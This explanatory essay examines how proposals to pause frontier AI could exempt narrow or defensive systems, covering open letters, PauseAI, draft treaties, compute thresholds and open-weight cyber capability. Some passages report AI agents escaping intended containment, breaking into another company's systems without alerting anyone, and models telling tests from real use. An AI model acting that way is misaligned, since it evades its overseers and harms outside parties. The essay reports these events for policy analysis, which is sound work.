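# Exemptions for narrow and defensive AI in proposals to pause frontier AI

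## What an exemption from an AI pause has to do

A pause on frontier AI is a voluntary or legal halt to developing artificial intelligence beyond a stated limit. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at any time, and only a handful of companies can afford to build them. Proposals for a pause differ in length and force. An open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill set out in September 2026 by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, would permanently forbid superintelligence and would pause other "advanced" AI until a new federal agency has safety rules and a review process running. It has not become law. Superintelligence usually means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, but the bill's definition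 also includes AI that only matches people across a broad range of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that might last decades.

The main fear behind these proposals is loss of control. A modern model's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than line-by-line programming, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can yet ensure that the resulting system will pursue the goals its makers intended. If such a system became capable enough, people might be unable to stop it. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and consider that risk unacceptably high. A halt would also hold back other dangers they list, such as engineered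 pathogens and mass surveillance, so a person can favour one without believing that people will lose control of AI.

Sanders (2026), in *Pause AI Development NOW*, based the case for a pause on an incident from a few weeks earlier. OpenAI had given a set of extremely hard tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out long jobs step by step on their own, and had intended to keep them off the internet. By Sanders's account, more than 1,000 of them got online anyway, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and broke into another company's computers, and none alerted a human. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that laboratory staff, including senior executives, had also asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They went to the government because, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum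 grows for safety slowdown* (2026), no laboratory can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage.

Almost nobody in this debate wants to stop all AI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that most research could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that the request applied to a very small group of developers. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues is among the strictest of these proposals, but it would still let people use today's models and would allow for self-driving cars and medical technology. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays will not escape from a data centre, so a pause that banned it would lose a lot of support without improving safety. Scher and colleagues still admit that their halt gives up some AI that would have done good. The exemption, meaning the part of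 AI that a pause leaves lawful, determines how much is given up and whether the loss includes things people need for their own protection.

### Which AI is which

General-purpose AI can do many unrelated tasks, including ones its makers did not build it for. One example is a chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and explains chemistry. Narrow AI does one task or a small family of them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the self-driving car as its example. The boundary between the two is not always obvious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of biological molecules, but researchers can adapt such models to various other tasks.

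"Tool AI" can fall on either side of this division. The term means AI that people direct and that does not pursue goals on its own. It covers both a translation program, which is narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions, which is fairly general. If somebody connects that chatbot to a company's computers and leaves it to work overnight, it is no longer a tool in this sense, even though the model itself has not changed.

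Nearly every proposal also refers to training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to make a model. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs an example through the model, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights slightly, then repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and training compute is the sum over the whole run. It is a total, like the mileage on a car, rather than a measure of how fast the chips work. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025. For leading models, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues.

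### What a pause could cost defenders

Exemptions matter because of the objection that a pause might weaken defenders more than attackers. Londoño (2026) makes this objection in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Londoño argues that defenders have to stay ahead because attackers can make up for not having the best model with more people and more hours. A pause, in Londoño's words, would "take the technological lead out of defenders' hands" while attackers catch up.

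Londoño extends the point to disease. Sanders had cited a Stanford team's use of AI to make new viruses as a reason to pause. Londoño sees a possible medicine in the same research. The viruses attack bacteria, including bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus of the same kind, so doctors might one day use them against infections that drugs no longer cure.

A third version concerns AI systems that misbehave. Some researchers hope AI can do much of the work of keeping AI under control. This was the aim of a team that OpenAI has since disbanded, and Scher and colleagues describe it as a key focus for a team at Anthropic. A pause at today's level could leave these researchers without the AI their plan relies on. Scher and colleagues doubt the plan because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones may be unsafe to rely on before anyone has solved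 it.

The strength of the objection depends on who pauses. If one country pauses and its adversaries carry on, Londoño is surely right about the lead. If everyone pauses, attackers stop getting new models too, although existing ones stay in circulation because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Scher and colleagues add that defence might not keep up even without a pause. Some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they may in computer security, there will probably be a period when attackers can already use AI but defenders have not yet used it to secure everything worth attacking. This is a serious argument for pausing, but a pause would still leave a hospital with a badly protected network exposed to attacks that use existing models.

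Some of the defensive AI the hospital needs is narrow, and few people would want to ban it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes a model that learns the normal readings of a power grid and raises an alarm at odd voltages or hidden software before equipment is damaged. Another model, built into DNA synthesis machines, would compare each order with a database of pathogen fragments. If all defensive AI were like this, the exemption would be fairly easy to write.

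Some AI used for defence is not narrow. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for computer security, to a small group of organisations that look after important software, under the name Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose frontier model, the kind of system a pause is meant to restrict. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, treated the arrangement as a head start that defenders could still waste.

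A model that is good at repairing software can also be good at attacking it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reported that the same improvements had made the model much better at both fixing and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to exploit flaws; the ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A month earlier, the company had described an older model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A law exempting models that "repair but cannot attack" would have relied on a description that was fair in March but false by April.

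Defensive and offensive work are hard to separate because they share most of their steps. To repair a security flaw, someone has to find it and work out what an intruder could do with it, and an intruder has to do the same. Biology has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute notes that in 2022 researchers showed that a narrow model meant for designing medicines could design new biochemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues write that in computer security, safeguards strict enough to block every request about attacks also hinder defenders.

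None of this settles whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could affect the balance between them and concludes that no single answer covers them all. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run but allow that attackers could gain in the short run, which is when an exemption has to work.

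### The exemption as a test

An exemption from an AI pause determines which systems may go ahead. It can fail by blocking a useful defensive tool or by admitting a system with dangerous offensive ability. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett also says a definition should be practicable, meaning that an official can easily tell from information that is usually available whether a case falls under the rule.

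An invented case shows how these requirements conflict. Suppose a country has banned the training of large AI models, and criminals keep attacking its hospitals with ransomware. Two firms apply for an exemption. The first wants to train an alarm that learns what normal traffic on a hospital network looks like and alerts a technician to anything unusual. The second wants to train a flaw-finder that locates weak points in hospital software and writes repairs.

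Parliament first exempts "AI for the protection of hospitals", which admits both the flaw-finder and the alarm. It should not have admitted the flaw-finder, because a criminal gang steals a copy and can use it to find ways into every hospital in the country. Parliament overreacts and denies the exemption to any model trained on records of past attacks. This stops the flaw-finder's successor, but it also wrongly blocks the alarm, whose makers need such records to teach it what an attack looks like. Parliament then exempts any model that, once finished, cannot break into a hospital. This rule would sort the two correctly if the inspector could test the finished models, but the inspection takes place before training starts, when there is only a statement of purpose, some data and an order for chips to examine.

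Forbidding the flaw-finder would also be an error, because the hospitals would lose the repairs that depend on it. An exemption that describes only the system can't get this case right, because the same system belongs in both the permitted and the forbidden category. If anything helps, it is probably a rule about who may hold it.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but they gave up on the idea because no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. Waiting until after training does little to solve the problem. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Testing is also risky in itself. The summer's break-ins all happened during evaluations, and Londoño attributes those at Anthropic and Meta to human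 error, because the testers had left the models connected to the internet. This is a good reason to improve test set-ups, and also to make a first check before testing begins. Scher and colleagues add that once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one, which requires far more intrusive policing.

Exemptions can be express or implied. An express exemption is a clause that names what stays lawful, while an implied exemption covers whatever the ban does not reach. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has both. Its implied exemption covers training runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval or oversight, whatever the system is for. The treaty's technical body may also grant express exemptions, which the draft calls "carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that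 the body's director judges safe. Carveouts can allow activity above the limit that applies to everyone else, but the United States or China could veto them. The 2023 letter relied on an implied exemption, with GPT-4 as the threshold.

Implied and express exemptions are prone to different mistakes. An implied exemption applies to any project below the pause's limit, whatever its purpose. This spares small defensive projects the paperwork, but it also spares small malicious ones, and it doesn't help a defender who needs a model above the limit. An express exemption can cover that defender, but an official has to decide whether the purpose is genuine and whether the system will stay within it.

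An exemption for narrow or defensive AI needs a criterion that someone can apply. Schuett recommended defining rules by what causes the risk (particular technical approaches, applications and capabilities) rather than by the word "AI". The six main candidates for a pause are a system's training compute, its generality, how far it acts without a person's approval, the field it serves, its dangerous capabilities, and whether an authority has approved that particular system or user.

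## What letters and campaigns leave alone, and whether it is enough for defence

The best-known calls for a pause are short texts meant to win signatures or members, and nearly all their exemptions are implied. Which AI systems a hospital or power company could still use therefore depends on the wording of the limit, which is loose in most of these texts.

### Where the calls draw the line

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called for a public and verifiable six-month halt that applied only to systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The signatories asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They said they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and objected instead to a race towards ever larger and less predictable models. They wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems more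 accurate, robust and trustworthy, which a defender would also want.

The letter does not specify in what respect a system has to be more powerful. A model might be better than GPT-4 at finding software flaws and worse at everything else. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute responded to this complaint in its FAQ, saying that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for power. A pause could therefore apply to runs above some threshold, but the institute did not propose a number. The same FAQ also described the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". Larger normally refers to the number of weights, and a smaller model that trains for longer on better data can outperform a larger one. This ambiguity is acceptable in an open letter, but a statute would have to resolve it so that a company could tell whether its next model was legal.

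PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, kept GPT-4 as the limit in its October 2024 proposal but tried to define it. A general AI system would count as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10¹² parameters (weights), used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. An inspector could check the first two conditions against records. The third leaves open what it means to exceed GPT-4's capabilities and also requires a forecast, and PauseAI did not specify whose forecast counts. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. A new model trained with that much compute would fall below the compute limit but could still be illegal if someone expected it to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

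In February 2025 PauseAI dropped GPT-4 from its main demand and called instead for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). The capability condition became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. GPT-4 itself scores roughly 86%, so the limit had hardly moved. A score is easier to check than "beyond GPT-4", but a general-knowledge exam is a poor measure of how well a model can break into computer systems.

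PauseAI says in both versions that it does not target narrow AI, "like image recognition used for diagnosing cancer". This is the closest any of these texts comes to an explicit exemption, but it fits poorly with the rules around it. The February version defines a "general" model by the three numbers alone. Taken literally, that definition makes an imaging system with more than 10¹² parameters general, even if it only analyses scans.

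Few people will build an imaging system that big, so the permit rule matters more in practice. Under both versions, new training runs above a certain size would need approval from an international agency. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example, which is a thousandth of the size at which the ban begins. The rule covers narrow models as well as general ones, so a hospital alarm with two billion parameters would not be banned but would still need a permit.

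PauseAI would also let developers deploy a model only if it has no dangerous capabilities, with no exception for defenders. Claude Mythos Preview would presumably fail this test, because it is good at exploiting software flaws as well as repairing them. The rule would keep it from attackers, but also from the organisations that use it to protect important software.

A later revision, dated April 2026, mostly concerns who decides. PauseAI (2026) wants an International AI Safety Agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, and would let a large enough coalition of countries veto even a safe superhuman system. On its website, PauseAI says it does not want to ban all AI, only to stop the development of "the largest general-purpose AI systems". Another PauseAI version of that answer adds that almost all existing AI would stay legal.

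"Largest" and "most powerful" are relative terms that only ever cover a few models at a time, whereas a limit fixed at GPT-4's level covers more developers every year. *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match the best in the world within a year or less. At that rate, home computers could run models at GPT-4's level in about 2024. A ban on training anything better would now affect many more developers than the very small group the Future of Life Institute had in mind.

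The most widely signed of these calls avoids this problem because its limit is far higher. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI scientists, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who otherwise agree on little in American politics.

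A short introduction above the statement says that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity" and contrasts them with superintelligence. In its announcement, the Future of Life Institute wrote that such tools could fuel a "pro-human AI renaissance". Elsewhere it recommended investing in "narrow and controllable general-purpose AI systems" for specific global problems, so it does not think a tool has to be narrow. These passages are encouraging for defenders, but they are commentary, and the demand itself has no clause that protects tools.

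The statement hardly needs an exemption, since nearly everything that exists today falls short of superintelligence. But it does not specify how close to superintelligence a developer may come. A company that sets out to build an excellent AI security engineer would not describe itself as developing superintelligence, yet it may produce something uncomfortably close. It is also unclear who would certify that scientists agree.

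The two invented hospital tools from the previous section show how much the choice of limit matters. All of these calls would allow the network alarm, although PauseAI's agency might have to approve it. The 2025 statement would easily allow the flaw-finder, but the gang that steals a copy would benefit just as much as the hospitals. The 2023 letter would let its makers train it only if it was no more powerful than GPT-4, which would probably make it a poor flaw-finder today. They could still use an existing model, since the letter covers only training.

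### The case that the exempted AI is too weak

An influential argument against the 2023 letter was that a pause would hinder safety research. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) argues that nobody gets a complicated system right the first time, so researchers have to watch a system misbehave, correct it and watch again. A pause at GPT-4 would leave them only models that, in Belrose's view, they could already align well, meaning they could get the models to try to do what people want. Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked mainly on theory, most of which Belrose thinks was useless or misleading.

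Belrose's argument applies with little change to computer security and disease, though Belrose did not discuss either. A security team also learns by testing its defences against a realistic opponent. If the strongest opponent it can practise against is several years old, the team will learn little about newer ones.

Events have supported the first half of this argument better than the second. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved models much stronger than GPT-4, and researchers who had only GPT-4 would probably never have seen such behaviour. But the break-ins also make Belrose's statement that "alignment is doing pretty well" look premature, and they show that an experiment on a strong model can harm people outside the laboratory. The objection is also somewhat weaker than it once was, because a pause that began now would leave researchers with models that already misbehave in instructive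 ways and that they could study for years.

PauseAI accepts part of the argument. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, it says it wants a way to approve certain training runs, partly so that safety researchers can keep learning. This is hard to reconcile with its own treaty measures, which allow the training of powerful general systems only if their safety "can be guaranteed". Nobody can give that guarantee for a run meant to find out how a model goes wrong. Research would need a separate rule, and Belrose expected such approvals to slow safety work much as the US drug regulator slows medical research.

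Belrose also objected that governments were unlikely to agree on an international pause, because each country gains by staying out or cheating. Some researchers would then move to laboratories in countries that had not paused, and Belrose thought the least cautious would go first. Companies inside the pause would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Belrose's example is a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that uses them more efficiently, which would exploit the gap between "larger" and "more powerful" that the 2023 FAQ left open. Belrose also opposed a pause that did bind the whole world, because the authority needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny.

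Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all the extra computing power at once when the pause ended, so capabilities might jump. Belrose considered such jumps the main source of danger because they leave little time to notice and fix mistakes.

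The same trend means that the exempted AI would keep improving. A model gives better answers when it can try many approaches, compare them and check its own work, and cheap chips make this affordable. A defender or an attacker could have last year's model go over a program a hundred times instead of once. PauseAI replies that it would pause the relevant hardware improvements too, which would deal with the sudden jump but also deny defenders this benefit.

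Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *d/acc* (2025) for speeding up technology in general while favouring the kinds that help people defend themselves over the kinds that help them do harm. The "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralised and democratic. Buterin shares the worry about superintelligent AI but does not want to respond by slowing everything down.

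As a fallback, Buterin proposed what Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, described as a global "soft pause button". It would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years to give people time to prepare. One critic called this naive without military enforcement, which they thought would never come. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very strong AI is difficult to some degree.

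A cut of this kind would affect defenders differently from a ban on training. Nobody would have to decide whether a model is narrow, or more powerful than GPT-4. But models need computing power to run as well as to train, so a hospital's alarm would remain legal and might have nothing to run on. If 1% of computing power were left, somebody would have to decide who gets it. Giving priority to hospitals and power grids would in effect be an exemption for defence, with the same problem of telling genuine defenders from people who falsely claim to be defenders.

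### Why defenders might lose without a pause

Scher and colleagues consider early help for defenders as an alternative to a halt and reject it as insufficient. They cite the hard-to-stop weapons and the head start for attackers discussed earlier, and warn that superintelligence might also make new kinds of weapon possible, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation. They conclude that at least one technology will almost certainly be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

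The phrase "at least one" is important to this argument. Suppose that AI makes ten new kinds of attack possible and that defenders have a 90% chance of coping with each. If the ten are independent, the chance that defenders cope with all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone can therefore be optimistic about each danger and still be pessimistic about the whole list. The numbers are invented, and real dangers are not fully independent, because a country that prepares well for one will often prepare well for others. Still, anyone who relies on defensive technology has to explain why it would succeed against nearly every danger.

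A supporter of Buterin's approach could answer that defenders do not need an advantage in every field, because a society can survive attackers having the advantage in one if the damage is limited and people can recover. This is plausible for computer crime, where victims usually survive and can restore their systems. It is less plausible for an engineered disease, and Scher and colleagues chose biological weapons as their example.

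Their argument also doesn't settle whether defence would succeed with the AI that a pause leaves lawful. It only gives reasons to think that defence would fail if AI development continued. Of those reasons, the new weapons that superintelligence might bring are no threat during a pause that works, but the other two apply in part to models that people already have. Critics like Belrose likewise show that a pause has drawbacks, but this is not enough to show that defenders would be safe without one. The remaining task is to compare what defenders and attackers would have on the day a pause began.

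### What each side would keep

Defenders could keep using every existing model. Even under the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would only check that chips run existing models or do other permitted work. Defenders would also gain time. At present, a team that has secured its software against one generation of models has to start again when a better one appears. During a worldwide pause, the team could spend years working through old code with the same tools while attackers got no new ones.

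It is less clear whether defenders could adapt those tools. Suppose criminals discover a new kind of flaw and a security company wants to teach an existing model to recognise it. The company would fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short extra round of training. The 2023 letter does not make clear whether fine-tuning counts as training a more powerful system. If it does, law-abiding defenders cannot train their models to recognise flaws discovered after the pause began, but if it doesn't, developers can also keep improving an old model's attack skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Chinese laboratories are already fine-tuning open-weight models to make them better at computer security tasks.

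Attackers would keep the open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, explains that a company running a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once the company publishes the weights, it can do none of this, and anyone can strip out the safeguards, copy the files and run them on a private machine.

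The safeguards that come with such models are weak anyway. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers asked again until it complied. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported a finding by the nonprofit SaferAI that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received.

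Open weights help defenders too. AISI points out that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it and send no data back to the provider, and that the provider cannot later change it or switch it off. A hospital with confidential records has good reasons to want this. But if a government applied something like PauseAI's rule on dangerous capabilities to models already in use, companies could withdraw only the closed ones. Defenders who depend on closed models would lose them, while attackers would keep the open models they already have.

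AISI has measured how strong the attackers' models are in two ways. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, the easiest of which a data analyst with no security training might solve, while the hardest require an expert with more than ten years' experience. The second uses simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One network, "The Last Ones", has about twenty machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which is roughly 20 hours of work for a human expert.

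GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the network test "The Last Ones", it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The network result is the weaker evidence because it comes from only a few networks, which were easier to attack than a well-guarded company because they had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

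CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, also judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for computer attacks when it came out, but well short of the strongest closed American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, led by Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, trail by six to seven months in cyber capability. That is higher than AISI's figure, but the two groups used different tests on different models, so the lag has not necessarily grown since AISI's report. The lag can disappear on a single skill. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, though it was behind both at turning flaws into working attacks.

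Attackers can do a good deal with a model that is half a year old. When developers fix a security flaw, the fix often becomes public before the update reaches users. An attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and attack everyone who has not yet updated. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Every attack needed only one click from the victim.

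This complicates the hope that defenders can become safe by fixing flaws. An AI that finds and fixes hundreds of flaws also gives attackers hundreds of hints, unless the updates go out very quickly. Faster updates would solve that problem, and no proposal for a pause prevents them, whereas giving the defender a stronger model would not help. Buterin's cut in computing power would not make these attacks too expensive for determined attackers either. If it made the work a hundred times more expensive, an attack of this kind would cost about $100,000, which is too much for a teenager but very little for an intelligence service.

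The lag matters because defenders with the best closed models can use it to prepare. AISI describes it as a window to act before today's strongest attack skills become available without safeguards. The effect of a pause on that window depends on who joins and where the limit is set.

If only American companies stopped, competitors would catch up in about the time they now lag behind. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 claim that six months was too short for other countries to catch up is no longer a safe assumption. The lag in cyber capability is now about six to seven months, and Epoch AI put the average lag in general capability at four months in May 2026. Scher and colleagues expected the nearest Chinese company to draw level only around six months after an American halt. Open-weight developers might take longer to match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5,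 made in April 2026, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether they can.

If every country stops at the level of today's best closed models, open-weight developers may lawfully keep training until they reach that level. The lag between open and closed models then disappears, and attackers can download a model about as good as the one Anthropic reserved for selected defenders. An exemption for all models "no more powerful than today's best" would have this effect unless it also restricted the release of weights.

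A worldwide limit well below today's best models, such as GPT-4's level or the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, would bar open-weight developers from training models as capable as the closed ones that already exist. Defenders with access to those closed models would therefore stay ahead, but only as long as nobody stole the weights or found a way to get much more out of a small training run. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly because of this second risk, since the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If everyone obeyed it, a low limit would protect defenders' existing lead better than a high one, though it would also hold them back, as Belrose feared, by denying them any better model.

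## Exempting AI by training compute

A limit on training compute exempts narrow AI without requiring a definition of "narrow". A government sets a maximum number of arithmetic operations, and any training run that uses fewer is lawful, whatever the model is for. Most narrow tools fall well below the limit. Suppose the network alarm from the invented hospital case has 100 million weights and learns from ten billion tokens, the small units (parts of words, or pieces of a log file) in which a model reads its data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations (FLOP) per weight for every token, so the alarm needs roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than one per cent of the lowest limit in the treaties below.

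### Why drafters count arithmetic

Training compute is easier to predict than a model's abilities. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a developer can estimate compute before training and an official can verify it afterwards. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised chips, so a compute limit need not affect small companies and university researchers.

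The estimate multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, the operations each chip can do per second, and the share of that speed it reaches in practice. In a small example from *Thomson* (2026), which documents the retraining of several existing models, one step used eight chips for 900 seconds. Each chip could do 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and reached 30% of that speed, so the total was 4.86 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

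The main uncertainty in the estimate is the share of full speed at which the chips ran. For Thomson-1.0-Large, the biggest of these models, assuming 30% throughout gives about 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Shares measured while training a smaller model give 4.6 × 10²³, and full speed would give 7.1 × 10²³. A threefold spread hardly matters when the limit is a hundred times higher, but it matters a lot to a company working just below the limit. Outsiders often can't make the estimate at all. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of compute thresholds, points out that most of the companies behind well-known commercial models do not disclose their training compute. An inspector therefore needs access to the company's records or its chips.

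Pistillo and colleagues recommend using compute only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because it does not track every risk or measure precisely how harmful a model may be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for an AI "pause button", also calls compute an indirect proxy, though a pragmatic one. A compute threshold that works well enough in a reporting law may be a poor choice for a pause. If a harmless medical model exceeds the threshold, an audit would take some of the developer's time, but a ban would keep the model from patients.

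### Three treaties

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed two thresholds for training compute. Below 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have no special duties. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, they would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10²⁴, the treaty would ban developing, possessing or using a system, including models that companies had already trained. According to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and GPT-4 took about ten times as much, which is about thirty times the limit. A hospital that relied on GPT-4 would have to stop using it, but a criminal with a copy of DeepSeek-V3 would probably keep using it illegally.

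Besides limiting compute, Miotti's treaty bans human-level AI of any size. It defines human-level AI partly as AI that is not confined to "a narrow or specific domain of expertise", so it still needs a definition of narrow, although only for very capable systems.

In the 2023 treaty, Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with numbers stored in shorter formats, such as 16 or 8 bits, which are faster. Under a literal reading of the definition, most of a modern training run would not count. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the operations as performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

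The 2023 treaty makes no exception for anyone. But in an October 2023 policy paper, Miotti and Wasil had proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international laboratory that would be the only one allowed to build models above 10²⁴ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes similar laboratories in other proposals. Under Bilge's proposal, only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, with an absolute ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would study how to make AI safe.

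Opponents of exempting an international laboratory argue that if the compute limit is low enough to cross safely, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects, and that if crossing it might be fatal, the laboratory is no safer than a company, because nobody knows how to keep control of the resulting model. This objection is strong against a laboratory that aims to build superintelligence but weaker against one that aims lower, because danger does not begin at an exact amount of compute. Drafters set their limits low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and a well-guarded laboratory could use some of that margin to train, say, a model that designs vaccines. The risk of misuse also depends heavily on who holds the model. Scholefield and colleagues nevertheless decline to exempt any international institute from the treaty they propose.

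The proposed treaty would use a compute threshold to determine which models need audits, and would require a pause only if a model fails its audit. The AI safety institutes, meaning AISI and its counterparts in other countries, would set the threshold. Auditors would examine models above the threshold during development, some with access to the models' inner workings, and would also check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause.

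A large defensive model could therefore go ahead through the normal process, which the other two treaties do not allow. But the institutes would have to consider malicious use as well as loss of control, and a tool that finds flaws in hospital software would probably have trouble passing a review for malicious use. Scholefield and colleagues also accept that tests cannot give total confidence that a model is safe, so their exemption for large models depends on how reliable the audits are.

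Scher and colleagues' draft treaty forbids new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. It also forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were open-weight. Scher and colleagues reason that a treaty can't stop people from using those models but can stop large changes to them.

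The rules for the middle band could be awkward for defenders. Before a run starts, the developer has to submit all the training code and give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the training data. Inspectors from both the United States and China then have to approve the run in writing, at the site, and either can refuse. An American company that wanted to train a large model to protect the power grid would have to open its records of past attacks to international staff and get a Chinese inspector's signature. The draft provides for access logs and bars inspectors from carrying data away, but some companies would still rather go without the model.

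### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on training also needs control over chips. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Three servers with eight H100s each, clustered in one building, would exceed that threshold.

One H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so sixteen perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At full speed, sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Training usually runs well below full speed, and at half speed these times double to about two weeks and four years. Scher and colleagues get a week and two years at half speed because they assume an 8-bit format, in which the chips run twice as fast.

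The owner of an unmonitored cluster can therefore exceed the lower limit easily and undetected. Exceeding the upper limit would take a very long time. The 10²³ limit on further training falls in between, and a determined group could exceed it in about ten weeks at full speed or five months at half speed.

The cap on clusters also affects people who only want to run a model. A hospital with three of those servers could keep them, but would probably have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, losing some of the privacy that makes open-weight models attractive.

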